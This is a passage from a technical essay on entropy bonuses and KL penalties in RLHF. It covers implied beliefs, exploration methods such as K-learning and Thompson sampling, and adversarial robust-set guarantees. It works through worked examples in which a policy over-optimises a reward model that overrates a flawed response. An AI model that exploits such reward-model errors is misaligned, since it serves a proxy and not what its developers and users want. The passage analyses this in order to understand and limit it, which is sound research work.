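The last row breaks the formula 1/π(y*)'s assumption that the agent uses the same policy on every attempt and remembers nothing about its failures. An agent with a memory would do better to try the possibilities in order of probability, without any randomness. Eysenbach and Levine also give the example of a physician who prescribes one medication, sees the patient return uncured, and recommends another. That physician remembers what failed, whereas one who followed the square-root policy would sometimes prescribe the drug that had just failed.

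The result also assumes that a policy can produce the required distribution over trajectories. This is restrictive in robotics, because the environment limits what a robot can bring about. The assumption does not restrict a language model that appends tokens, since it can in principle produce any distribution over responses. In a variant of the problem, success depends only on the final state and action, which suits a robot that may take any route to its goal. The variant changes little for a language model, because the final state contains all the text written so far.

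Eysenbach and Levine checked the result on ten random problems with five actions each, and the maximum-entropy policy converged to the policy that needed the fewest attempts. They set the reward for each action to half the log of its probability of being the target. The experiment therefore confirms the algebra but does not test whether a reward from some other source corresponds to a sensible belief.

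### The belief that a reward model implies

Any reward function r corresponds to some belief p about the hidden target. Solving for p gives p(y) ∝ exp(2r(y)/α), so every maximum-entropy policy is optimal under some belief. Eysenbach and Levine suggest that this might explain why maximum-entropy methods do well in practice, but they acknowledge the obvious criticism that their proof does not establish where the reward would come from. In RLHF the reward comes from a network trained on comparisons, and we can work out the belief it implies.

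The three responses have proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 5, and the last is worthless. With an entropy bonus at α = 1, the policy writes this flawed response 93.6% of the time, which is optimal for an agent that is 99.7% sure that the flawed response is the correct one. The implied belief therefore favours the proxy's top choice even more strongly than the policy does. Doubling α lowers the implied belief to 93.6%, without any new information about the reward.

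With a KL penalty, the implied belief is proportional to π0(y)²·exp(2r(y)/α). In the example at α = 1, it gives the flawed response a probability of 0.3%. The extra doubt comes entirely from the reference model, which rarely generates the flawed response, and not from an estimate of how reliable the reward model is.

### One answer or many

A chatbot usually gives one answer to a question, so the first column of the table is the relevant one. Always looking left succeeds 80% of the time, while the square-root policy succeeds 60% of the time. Randomness lowers the chance of success on a single attempt and can help only if there are later attempts. Eysenbach and Levine cite a comparison in which Yale students nearly always matched their choices to the probabilities of the outcomes, while rats almost always picked the likelier option. The rats' strategy is better when each choice counts separately.

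Users do ask again when an answer fails, but the failed answer normally stays in the model's context, so trying something different makes more sense than sampling again from the same distribution. Most requests also have more than one acceptable answer, and some failures do more harm than others. The hidden-target problem would count a dull answer and dangerous medical advice each as one more attempt.

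Some uses come much closer to the assumptions. A programmer might draw a hundred solutions from a model, each without memory of the others, run them through tests, and keep one that passes. The programmer can tell from the tests which draws succeed, and a failed draw wastes only computing time. A model that always wrote the same program would gain nothing from the other 99 draws. Even then, the square-root policy is optimal only when the number of attempts is unlimited, and the best policy becomes deterministic as that number falls to one.

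Eysenbach and Levine also prove that the maximum-entropy policy is the best response to an adversary who chooses the reward from a certain set. This worst-case guarantee does not require the agent to have any beliefs.

### One unknown action among a hundred

If a policy's randomness expressed uncertainty, it should lead the agent to try actions whose value it does not know. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) gives a simple problem in which the randomness does not do this. The agent chooses repeatedly among N actions. Action 1 always earns 1. Action 2 always earns the same amount, but the agent does not know whether this is +2 or −2. Each of the others earns slightly less than 1, say 0.999. The agent knows these rules from the start.

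If +2 and −2 are equally likely, trying action 2 first is the best plan for any run of more than three rounds. If the reward is 2, the agent keeps choosing action 2. If it is −2, the agent has lost 3 compared with action 1 and switches to action 1 for all remaining rounds. The expected regret, meaning the shortfall compared with an agent that knew the rewards from the start, is 1.5.

Soft Q-learning is the standard algorithm that applies the soft Bellman equations to estimated rewards. It gives action 2 its average reward of 0. With N = 100 and α = 1, and treating 0.999 as 1, it chooses action 2 with probability

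exp(0) / [exp(0) + 99·exp(1)] = 1/(1 + 99e) ≈ 0.4%.

The algorithm takes about 270 rounds on average to try action 2, the only action that could teach it anything. It chooses actions 3 to 100 nearly 99% of the time, even though action 1 always earns more. Lowering the temperature makes action 2 even rarer, and an infinitely high temperature makes all the actions equally likely, which raises action 2's share only to 1%. The policy also stays random after the agent learns what action 2 earns. If action 2 earns 2, the policy at α = 1 still chooses it only 2.7% of the time.

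Thompson sampling (1933) gets its randomness from the agent's beliefs. Before each round, the agent draws one version of the world from its posterior and takes the action that would be best in that version. In this example, half the time it draws the version in which action 2 is good, and so tries action 2. Otherwise it takes action 1, learns nothing and draws again in the next round. On average it loses 1 by waiting if action 2 is good and 3 by trying it once if it is bad, so its expected regret is 2. After one try of action 2, only one version of the world remains in the posterior, and the policy becomes deterministic.

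Eysenbach and Levine mention that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning can be viewed as Thompson sampling, with the exponentiated reward as the posterior. This is true under the belief that each response's true reward equals its proxy reward, r(y), plus an independent error drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with scale α. Under that belief, the probability that a response is the best is proportional to exp(r(y)/α), and an entropy-bonus policy samples each response with that same probability.

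The belief is strange, though. It assumes errors of the same typical size for every response, whereas in the hundred-action problem only one reward is uncertain. In the example with three responses, it assigns a 94% chance to the flawed response truly being the best and almost no chance to a score being five points too high. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in gold reward to responses unlike the reward model's training data, so errors in real reward models are probably neither equal in size nor independent.

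O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that the "posterior" in control as inference is generally not closely related to the probability, given the agent's evidence, that an action is the best. They acknowledge that algorithms based on it perform very well where exploration is not the main difficulty. They also think the framework is valuable for understanding those algorithms if one treats its probabilities as dummy variables.

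### Averaging over beliefs after exponentiating

The failure has a fairly small repair. Soft Q-learning averages the possible rewards of an action and then exponentiates the average. K-learning, which O'Donoghue had proposed in 2018, exponentiates each possible reward first and then averages over the agent's beliefs. The value of an action with an uncertain reward becomes

α·log E[exp(r/α)],

where the expectation is over what the reward might be, given the evidence so far. At α = 1, response B, worth 3 or −1, now has a value of 2.33 against 1 for response A, and the policy favours it by 3.8 to 1. In the hundred-action problem, the share of choices that go to action 2 before the agent has tried it depends on the temperature as follows:

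| Temperature α | Soft Q-learning | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.02% | 22% |
| 0.1 | Below 0.0001% | 99% |

As the temperature falls, soft Q-learning chooses the unknown action less often, while K-learning chooses it more often. O'Donoghue and colleagues report that K-learning's expected regret stays below about 2.2 regardless of the number of actions, N, whereas soft Q-learning's grows at least in proportion to N.

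The formula is the same average of exponentials that made the lottery look attractive under naive conditioning, although here it averages over the agent's uncertainty about a fixed reward instead of over random outcomes. Buying more tickets doesn't make a lottery less random, so a policy that assumes good luck loses money. But an agent can learn a fixed reward by trying the action once, and what it learns can make up for a low reward on that attempt.

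In problems with many states, K-learning approximates this value by adding a bonus of σ²/(2αn) to the estimated reward, where σ is a constant and n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. This bonus shrinks as n grows, whereas an entropy bonus doesn't include a count of past actions. K-learning also changes its temperature on a schedule as evidence accumulates, so its policy can become less random over time.

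O'Donoghue and colleagues prove a bound on the KL divergence from the true probabilities of optimality to the K-learning policy. This divergence is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to an action that might be the best, so an agent that keeps it finite will eventually try every such action. Variational methods usually minimise the divergence in the opposite direction, which would allow the policy to give some of these actions zero probability forever.

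The difference persists in larger problems. In the test environment DeepSea, the agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and drops one row at each step, moving either left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, which the agent can reach only by moving right at every step. The number of episodes that soft Q-learning needed grew roughly exponentially with the size of the grid, while K-learning and Thompson sampling solved much larger grids. O'Donoghue and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the tables of values with neural networks, using an ensemble of 20 networks to approximate the posterior for K-learning and Thompson sampling.

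### Staying consistent with a belief

Getting the probabilities right at each step is still not enough. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) show why in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, using a chain of states. At each state the agent can leave for zero reward or move right for a tiny negative reward. The reward at the far end is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent learns which when it gets there.

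Leaving the chain at once is best if the reward is −1, and going all the way to the end is best if it is +1. An agent that considers the two rewards equally likely gives each action at each state a 50% chance of being best. These probabilities are correct, but an agent that samples from them separately at every state often leaves partway along the chain, which is wrong for either reward. With twenty decisions along the chain, it reaches the end about once in a million episodes. Soft Q-learning has the same problem because it makes the same 50–50 choices.

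The agent should instead evaluate whether an action is best given that every earlier action was also best. Moving right is best only if the reward is +1, so an agent that has moved right once should continue to the end. This policy reaches the end in two episodes on average. Thompson sampling also takes two, because it samples one version of the world and acts on it for the whole episode. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent.

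Calculating these probabilities exactly is usually intractable, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with a method called VAPOR. If λ is the probability that the optimal policy takes a certain action in a certain state, and the agent's uncertainty about the reward there has a scale of σ, then the expected reward, given that the action is optimal, is at most

(average reward) + σ·√(−2·log λ).

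VAPOR chooses the values of λ that maximise the sum of λ times this bound over all states and actions. In the hundred-action problem, σ is 2 for action 2 and zero for the others. The solution gives 56% of the choices to action 1 and 44% to action 2, which is close to the true 50% chance that action 2 is the best. Actions 3 to 100 get none, and the solution does not depend on how many such actions there are.

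The term added to the average reward is the sum of two equal parts. The first, −τ·log λ, is an entropy bonus whose temperature, τ = σ/√(−2·log λ), is set separately for each action in each state. The second, σ²/(2τ), is a bonus for uncertainty, much like the one in K-learning. When the agent has no uncertainty about an action's reward, the temperature for that action is zero, and so is its entropy bonus. A method that accounts for uncertainty can therefore include an entropy bonus, if the weight of the bonus comes from an estimate of that uncertainty. In RLHF, by contrast, α is a single number for all responses, and developers usually choose it by testing which value works well in training.

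Thompson sampling, K-learning and VAPOR all assume that trying an action provides evidence about the true reward. This assumption fails in ordinary RLHF because the reward model is frozen during training, so sampling a response only returns the score the model already assigns to it. More samples cannot show that the score is wrong unless developers also collect new human judgements. Without them, a bonus for uncertain responses would push the policy towards the responses on which the reward model is least reliable. When the reward model is frozen, the objective should instead lower the scores of these responses, which requires it to include a distribution over possible rewards.

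### A dispute over the prior

Korbak and colleagues argued that fine-tuning a language model is best viewed as Bayesian inference. When Korbak presented the argument on an online forum, it led to a disagreement over where uncertainty about the reward belongs.

One reader accepted the distinction between choosing a target distribution and approximating it, but objected to the random target. The reader argued that the best action is not random, and that a model should usually converge to the output that looks best given its beliefs. Randomness can help when someone draws several samples from a model without memory, but then the reward should measure the value of the whole set. If the aim is ten different answers, each answer should score lower the more it resembles the others. Keeping the model close to web text is a poor way to get this variety. The reader gave two practical reasons for using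 a KL penalty: it keeps the model exploring, and it slows the policy's changes so that the reward model can keep up.

Korbak replied that it may be unrealistic to assume a perfect reward model. Web text contains human knowledge, rules of reasoning and values, and might already be roughly in line with what people want. If so, the reward model only has to be accurate on such text, and the reference model can supply the rest. As Korbak put it, "you shouldn't trust your reward model blindly, you should still have some prior". Another reader agreed, and doubted that people could ever give good feedback on a task such as telling the truth. Staying close to existing data would then be an important protection against optimising for bad feedback.

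Korbak conceded part of the objection when asked about models that call search engines or talk to people. If the goal is to build a decision-maker, and training on text is only a step towards it, then staying close to the original distribution may have only instrumental value. Closeness to human text may be valuable in itself when the goal is a source of knowledge that people can consult. The objection has more weight now because developers use language models as agents far more than they did then.

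The objection is right about randomness. When choosing a single answer, a model that accounted for the uncertainty in each score would avoid answers whose high scores it had grounds to distrust, but it would still have no reason to choose at random. However, "best in light of its beliefs" assumes the policy has beliefs about the reward model's errors, and training on a frozen score does not provide them. Korbak's prior partly makes up for this, because the reference model contains information about good responses that the reward model may lack.

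However, this prior is a distribution over texts, and doubt about the reward requires a distribution over reward functions. If developers collect ten times as many comparisons, someone who reasons about the reward itself will trust the new reward model more, especially on the kinds of response the comparisons covered. The extra data affects the tilted distribution only by changing the scores. The developers can lower α by hand, but this increases the influence of every score by the same factor, including the scores of strange responses unlike any in the comparisons. Korbak's post also suggested estimating the uncertainty of each score separately, so that uncertain scores would affect the policy less, but the KL penalty can't provide those estimates.

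## How much reward error the entropy bonus insures against

An entropy bonus or a KL penalty can protect a policy against some errors in its reward, even if nobody has estimated where those errors are. If the true reward differs from the proxy reward only in certain ways, the policy's average true reward is guaranteed not to fall below a minimum that depends only on the proxy, the temperature and the reference model. The altered reward functions for which this guarantee holds make up the robust set.

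The proof treats training as a game between two players. The first chooses a policy, and the second, an imaginary adversary, sees the policy and then changes the rewards, within limits, to make the policy do as badly as possible. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always chooses rock loses to any opponent who notices. A policy that always gives the same response is vulnerable in the same way, because the adversary has to lower only one reward.

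### The adversary's limits and best move

Let Δr(y) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward for response y. The altered reward is then r(y) − Δr(y), and a negative Δr(y) means that the adversary raises the reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that training with a KL penalty corresponds to an adversary who may choose any changes that satisfy

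Σ π0(y)·exp(Δr(y)/α) ≤ 1.

If the adversary changes no rewards, the sum already equals its limit of 1, so it can lower one reward only by raising another. Because of the exponential, one large reduction uses far more of the limit than several small ones.

To find the changes that hurt a given policy π most, multiply and divide each term of the sum by π(y) and take the logarithm. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

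log Σ π(y)·[π0(y)·exp(Δr(y)/α) / π(y)] ≥ E[Δr(y)]/α − KL(π‖π0),

where the expectation is over responses from π. The left-hand side is at most zero for any permitted change. Rearranging gives

E[Δr(y)] ≤ α·KL(π‖π0).

The adversary can therefore lower the policy's average reward by at most α·KL(π‖π0), which is exactly the KL penalty. The two sides are equal when

Δr(y) = α·log[π(y)/π0(y)].

The adversary's best move is to lower the reward for responses that training has made more likely and raise it for those it has made less likely. In this worst case, the policy's expected reward is E[r(y)] − α·KL(π‖π0), which is the training objective J. Maximising J therefore means choosing the policy that does best against this adversary.

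For the tilted distribution, log[π(y)/π0(y)] equals r(y)/α − log Z, so the adversary's best move lowers each reward by r(y) − α·log Z. Every response then has the same reward, α·log Z, a condition game theorists call indifference. An optimal policy must meet this condition, because if one response still earned more than the others, the first player could do better by choosing it more often.

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee derived the one-step result in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014). Their adversary can reduce rewards by any amount, but it incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the size of each reduction. The derivation uses convex duality, which rewrites a convex function, here the KL penalty, as the maximum of a family of linear functions, one for each choice of Δr.

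*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extends the duality to any concave objective, including those for imitating an expert and for exploring without a reward. When the policy is penalized for its KL divergence from a uniform policy, the adversary's penalty is α times the amount by which the average of exp(Δr(y)/α) exceeds 1, where Δr(y) is how much the adversary lowers the reward of response y. With three responses and α = 1, the adversary's penalty is 0.57 for lowering one reward by 1 and 49 for lowering it by 5.

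The regularised policy is also optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the adversary's reward. Husain and colleagues consider this striking, but their proof shows that in the usual case every policy earns the same return under that reward, so the guaranteed minimum is the more useful result.

### The guarantee applied to three responses

In the example with three responses, the reward model overrates the flawed response by 5 points and scores the other two correctly. At α = 1, the adversary's best move against the KL-penalised policy lowers the reward for the flawed response by 3.55 and for the better response by 0.55, and raises it for the ordinary response by 0.45. All three responses then have a reward of 1.45, the guaranteed minimum. The policy's mean true reward is 1.48.

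The other two settings turn out much worse:

| | KL penalty, α = 1 | KL penalty, α = 0.5 | Uniform reference, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum, α·log Z | 1.45 | 1.89 | 3.97 |
| Mean true reward | 1.48 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Σ π0·exp(Δr/α) for the real error | 1.15 | 23.0 | 50.1 |
| Average reward lost to the real error | 0.17 | 2.53 | 4.68 |
| Largest loss covered, α·KL | 0.21 | 1.51 | 0.82 |

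At α = 0.5, the policy earns less than half the guaranteed minimum, and with a uniform reference it earns about 3% of that minimum. This does not contradict the theorem, because the real error exceeds the limit the theorem places on the adversary. The sum in the third row must be at most 1, but it is 23 in one case and 50 in the other.

The sum is also slightly above 1 in the first column, but the minimum still holds there. If an error is in the robust set, every policy earns at least its own value of J. For a single policy, a weaker condition is enough: the error must reduce that policy's reward by no more than α·KL(π‖π0) on average. At α = 1, the real error reduces reward by 0.17, which is less than the penalty of 0.21. Being in the robust set is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the minimum to hold. As α falls, the minimum stops holding at about 0.87, close to the temperature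 at which the true reward peaks. Developers cannot check the weaker condition in practice because they would need to know the true reward.

The guaranteed minimum also rises as over-optimisation lowers the true reward. Lowering α always raises α·log Z. As α approaches zero, α·log Z approaches the highest proxy reward, 5, while the true reward approaches zero. The minimum is the best achievable value of the training objective, so it includes the proxy's errors, and a high value is no evidence that the policy is safe from them.

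Lowering every proxy score by the same amount does not change the policy, but it can bring the real error inside the robust set, which makes the minimum valid. At α = 1, subtracting 0.14 is just enough, and it lowers the minimum to 1.31, barely above the reference model's true reward of 1.30. At α = 0.5, the subtraction has to be 1.57, which lowers the minimum to 0.32. With a uniform reference, the minimum drops to 0.05. Calculating any of these three minimums requires knowing which response the reward model overrates and by how much.

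### A disagreement about a constant

Eysenbach and Levine (2021) derived a robust set for the entropy bonus in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, a year before Brekelmans and colleagues published theirs. Eysenbach and Levine give an example with two actions, whose rewards are 2 and 1. At α = 1, the entropy-bonus policy chooses the first action 73% of the time. Its average reward of 1.73 and entropy of 0.58 add up to an objective of 2.31.

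This is an odd figure for a guaranteed minimum, because it is higher than either reward. It can hold only if the altered rewards are higher than the originals. Eysenbach and Levine's limit on the adversary, written for any temperature, is

Σ exp(Δr(y)/α) ≤ 1,

without the reference probabilities. No term can exceed 1, so the adversary cannot lower any reward. The worst permitted case raises both rewards to 2.31. The original rewards are outside the robust set, and Eysenbach and Levine say openly that the guarantee does not cover the reward function used in training. They also report, with some surprise, that raising the temperature makes the robust set smaller.

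Brekelmans and colleagues find these conclusions unsatisfying and recommend analysing the entropy bonus as a KL penalty with a uniform reference. The two objectives differ by the constant α·log N, where N is the number of actions, so they have the same optimal policy but different guarantees. In the two-action example, the guaranteed minimum falls by log 2 to 1.62. The robust set now contains the original rewards, under which the policy earns 1.73, and some rewards that are lower for one action and higher for the other. The set also grows with the temperature, as one would expect.

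Both calculations are correct. Suppose the limit on the adversary is Σ exp(Δr(y)/α) ≤ K for some positive number K. By the same derivation as before, the policy's worst-case reward is

E[r(y)] + α·H(π) − α·log K.

Eysenbach and Levine's result corresponds to K = 1, and Brekelmans and colleagues' result to K = N. A larger K allows more errors but guarantees less reward. The same policy therefore has a different guarantee for each K, and whether a higher temperature makes it "more robust" depends on which guarantees one compares. K = N is the more natural choice, because a guarantee that fails when the reward model is exactly right is hard to use.

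The choice of constant does not change the policy. In the three-response example, the entropy-bonus policy gives the flawed response 94% of the time under either analysis. With K = 1, the guaranteed minimum would be 5.07, which is higher than even the flawed response's proxy reward.

### Pendulum, cheetah and grid world

Husain and colleagues trained policies on altered rewards and tested them on the true ones. They used soft actor-critic, a standard maximum-entropy algorithm, with several weights on the entropy bonus. In the first task, the policy has to swing a pendulum up and balance it. They added a random amount averaging 5 wherever the true reward was −5 or lower. Poor positions then earned much more reward, but the upright position still earned the most. In the second task, the policy has to make a simulated two-legged cheetah run, and they added about 3 wherever the true reward was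 zero or negative.

In both tasks, a moderate entropy bonus gave a higher true reward than no bonus, but performance declined once the bonus's weight reached 1 for the pendulum and 2.5 for the cheetah.

These results are encouraging, but the guarantee does not explain them. The altered rewards were practically never lower than the true ones, so going from the training reward to the true reward means lowering some rewards and raising none. With a uniform reference, that breaks the adversary's limit at every temperature. Better exploration might explain the results instead. A policy without an entropy bonus might get stuck in a mediocre position that earned an acceptable altered reward, while a more random policy would be more likely to try standing upright, which earned more. The entropy bonus would then have helped the policy find the maximum of the altered reward, which was also the maximum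 of the true reward. Finding the maximum would not help if a bad response had the highest score.

Eysenbach and Levine tested their theorem more directly on four simulated control tasks. They compared a maximum-entropy algorithm with standard reinforcement learning and with a method that trains against adversarial rewards, and scored each policy on the worst reward in its robust set, r − log π. Both the maximum-entropy algorithm and standard reinforcement learning could earn a high ordinary reward, but only the maximum-entropy algorithm did well in the worst case. The average of r − log π is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, so the test scored each policy on almost the same objective that the maximum-entropy algorithm optimised, with only a different weight on entropy. The result confirms that the algorithm works, but does not show that the errors of real reward functions fall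 inside the robust set.

Brekelmans and colleagues use a grid world to show what the adversary does over more than one step. The agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. They trained policies with three strengths of regularisation and calculated the worst-case reward change for every move. In the square just left of the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the pill and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. These changes leave the agent indifferent between all its moves, which confirms that the policies are optimal. Strong regularisation protects against larger changes but lowers the guaranteed minimum. With weak regularisation, the policy is almost deterministic and the adversary can change very little.

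Maximum-entropy methods owe much of their practical reputation to how they handle changes in the environment rather than in the reward. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The standard policy always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy used many routes, some of which still worked. In a peg-insertion task, an optimiser searched for the most damaging position of the hole. Only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither policy coped with larger shifts.

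The formal guarantee for a change in the environment requires training on a more pessimistic reward, which depends on the logarithm of the original reward and on how random the environment is. More importantly, the obstacle's position was unrelated to what the policy had learnt to prefer. Spreading out over many routes protects well against an obstacle that blocks a few of them, but an error in a reward model is different because training shifts probability towards the responses that the model overrates.

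Randomness can also hurt performance when the reward is correct. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) found that an entropy bonus can make training fail on control tasks that need precise actions, including some that algorithms without the bonus can learn.

### The errors inside the robust set

The formula for the robust set contains only α and π0, and neither depends on where the reward model is wrong or how much data it was trained on.

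The formula also limits how far the reward model can overrate any one response. No single term of the sum can exceed 1, so

Δr(y) ≤ α·log[1/π0(y)].

For the flawed response, which has a reference probability of 0.001, the limit is 6.91 at α = 1 and 3.45 at α = 0.5. The real error of 5 points is therefore outside the robust set at α = 0.5, regardless of the reward errors on the other two responses. At α = 1, it would be inside the set if the reward model also underrated each of the others by at least 0.16. With a uniform reference over three responses, the limit is 1.10 at α = 1.

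If many responses share a flaw, their combined probability under π0 replaces π0(y) in this limit. Suppose half of all possible responses exploit the same error. With a uniform reference, the robust set then allows the reward model to overrate them by at most 0.69α, however many responses there are. If the reference model instead gives these responses a combined probability of one in a million, the limit rises to 13.8α.

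As α grows, the adversary's limit approaches the condition that the average of Δr(y) under the reference model is zero or less, so even at very high temperatures the reward model may overrate some responses only if it underrates others enough to compensate. As α shrinks to zero, the limit approaches the condition that the reward model overrates nothing. At every temperature in between, an error that only inflates scores is outside the set unless one first lowers all the scores, as in the example, and accepts a lower minimum.

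The errors behind over-optimisation tend to be those that fit this set worst. Training favours high-scoring responses, and the most damaging errors are large overestimates, with no reason to expect matching underestimates elsewhere. The theory therefore predicts that a KL penalty will protect against overrated responses if the reference model assigns them a low enough probability for the size of the error and the temperature. An entropy bonus will do so only if these responses make up a small enough share of all possible responses. A better reward model would make fewer or smaller errors, but it would not direct the insurance towards those that remain.

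### Choosing the robust set first

The duality also works in reverse, so one can start with a set of candidate reward functions and look for a training reward that makes the policy robust to them. Eysenbach and Levine prove that for any such set, there is a training reward whose maximum-entropy policy achieves the best possible worst-case reward. One such training reward is log π*, where π* is the policy with the best worst case, but anyone who knew π* would not need to train. Eysenbach and Levine also give an approximate method, which requires someone to supply the candidates and then searches for a training reward whose robust set contains them all. On ten small problems, each with five actions and five candidate reward functions, it achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing actions uniformly at random and 56% for optimising the lowest candidate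 reward for each action.

Later work varies the set in other ways. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards variety in the states a policy visits and derives a robust set that limits changes to the average reward in each state. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the uncertain rewards first and uses the same duality to replace the adversary with a regularisation term, which takes much less computation.

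*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies an explicit set of possible rewards to RLHF. In its version for a single prompt, the true rewards can be anything within a distance δ of the proxy rewards. The aim is to minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy under the true rewards. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes in reward, the worst case can put the whole of δ on a single response, one with a high proxy reward but too little probability under the policy.

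In the three-response example, δ = 5 is just enough to include the real error. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret then gives the flawed response 80% of the time and the better response 20%. Its mean true reward is 0.40, which is 1.60 below the best possible, the largest shortfall the guarantee allows. The guarantee is weak because the set allows a five-point error in any response's reward, in either direction. A stronger guarantee would need a set that allowed large errors only where the reward model had little evidence, and defining such a set requires an estimate of how uncertain each score is.

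## What the entropy bonus does to a model that writes text

An entropy bonus is a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution, so how well it works depends on how sensible it is to act uniformly at random. That is a tolerable starting point for many robots, but a language model that draws every token from its whole vocabulary with equal probability practically never produces a sentence. When Çağatan and Akgün replaced the KL penalty in RLHF with an entropy bonus, the policies either over-optimised the reward or did about as well as a policy trained with neither term.

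### Random torques and random tokens

A robot arm chooses a torque for each joint many times a second. A random torque moves the arm slightly, similar torques have similar effects, and the next action can correct a poor one. In simulation, the reward usually comes from the arm's actual position rather than from a network trained on comparisons. An entropy bonus does little harm under these conditions, and the variety it produces can help the arm find a better route.

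Random choices are much more harmful in text. Çağatan and Akgün's models wrote summaries of up to 53 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which allows roughly 10²⁴⁹ different full-length strings. If three tokens at each step would continue the summary acceptably, about 10²⁵ of those strings are acceptable summaries, or one in 10²²⁴.

Under an entropy bonus, the probability that the best policy gives to each kind of string depends on both the number of such strings and their rewards. Acceptable summaries receive most of the probability only if their reward is at least α·log(10²²⁴) ≈ 515α higher than that of meaningless strings. For a robot arm that takes 53 steps and has one acceptable torque in ten at each step, the required difference in reward is 122α.

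*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) proves a bound with the same logarithm for policies trained with an entropy bonus. The shortfall from the best possible reward is at most an optimisation error, which the bonus can reduce, plus α times the log of the number of all responses divided by the number of optimal ones. In games and classic control, the numbers of actions and steps are typically in the hundreds, so the second term stays manageable. In Shen's toy problem with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when 5 or fewer were. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that entropy bonuses can fail on control tasks that require precise actions.

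Language models concentrate their probability on very few tokens. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, on average, fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary had a probability above one in a million. An entropy bonus moves probability from those few tokens to the rest. In one of the paper's training runs, a coefficient of 0.05 drove the policy to a uniform distribution.

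Hu and colleagues explain this by the factor 1 + log π(a) in the gradient of the entropy, which is largest in size for the least likely tokens. They acknowledge that the factor describes pressure on probabilities and that the actual update also depends on how the network produces them. In a softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, the push on each output is also proportional to the token's current probability, so a token with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ hardly moves at first. The size of the factor is therefore a poor guide to how fast a policy will deteriorate. The direction of the change is clearer, because the bonus does not distinguish plausible alternatives from meaningless ones.

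The reward model could in principle make up for this by scoring every meaningless string very low. But its training data contained almost no such strings, so its scores for them are extrapolations. If it mistakenly gave a top score to only one meaningless string in 10¹⁰⁰, there would be 10¹⁴⁹ meaningless strings with top scores, compared with 10²⁵ acceptable summaries.

### More tokens, more entropy

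Without a correction for length, an entropy bonus grows with every extra token. If each token adds 0.5 nats of entropy, another 20-token sentence increases the bonus by 10α, regardless of its content.

The entropy bonus rewards random tokens even more inside a long response. If a policy with Qwen's vocabulary and 0.5 nats of entropy per token replaces 1% of its tokens with random ones, its entropy rises by about 0.17 nats per token. Over a derivation of 8,000 tokens, the gain is about 1,360 nats for 80 random tokens. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, an entropy coefficient of only 0.001 makes the bonus for these tokens larger than that reward. Hu and colleagues point out that random tokens also do more damage in a long derivation than in a short reply, because every later step depends on them.

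Dividing the bonus by length, as Çağatan and Akgün did, removes this direct reward for longer responses. It does not change which tokens the bonus favours, since the bonus per token is still larger when a response's tokens are less likely.

### The missing pull towards the reference model

The KL penalty and the entropy bonus behave very differently once the policy starts to drift. For example, a prompt might have one good and one flawed response, with the reference model giving the flawed one a probability of 0.1%. The table shows the slope of each term in the objective as probability moves to the flawed response, in units of α. A positive slope means that the term rewards making the flawed response more likely.

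| Current probability of the flawed response | Entropy bonus | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +6.9 | 0 |
| 1% | +4.6 | −2.3 |
| 10% | +2.2 | −4.7 |
| 50% | 0 | −6.9 |
| 90% | −2.2 | −9.1 |

The KL penalty has no effect while the policy matches the reference model, and pushes back harder the further the policy moves away. The entropy bonus pushes the policy toward the flawed response most strongly when that response is rarest, and pushes against it only once it is the more likely of the two. In every row the two slopes differ by 6.9, the natural log of the 999 to 1 odds the reference model gives against the flawed response.

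In text, more than one string usually has the same flaw. If a million equally likely strings share it, and there is still only one good response, the entropy slope rises by log(1,000,000) = 13.8 in every row. The entropy bonus then pushes probability towards the flawed strings even when they already have 90% of it. The KL slopes don't change as long as the million strings together have a reference probability of 0.1% and the policy keeps their relative proportions.

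During training, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty both affect the policy by changing the rewards of sampled responses. The length-normalised bonus adds α to the reward of a summary whose tokens have an average log probability of −1, and 4α to that of an incoherent summary with an average of −4. The KL penalty depends on how the policy's log probabilities compare with the reference model's. If the reference model gives the incoherent summary an average log probability of −7, the penalty is 3α per token.

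An entropy bonus discourages collapse onto a single high-scoring text or opening line, as in the stories that Raychev and colleagues studied, but it does not penalize a policy for moving from varied good answers to equally varied bad ones.

### Maximum-entropy training on Reddit summaries

Çağatan and Akgün tested the bonus on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. They used open Pythia models from 2023 with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Their training algorithm, RLOO, compares the reward of each summary the model generates with the average reward of its other summaries of the same post.

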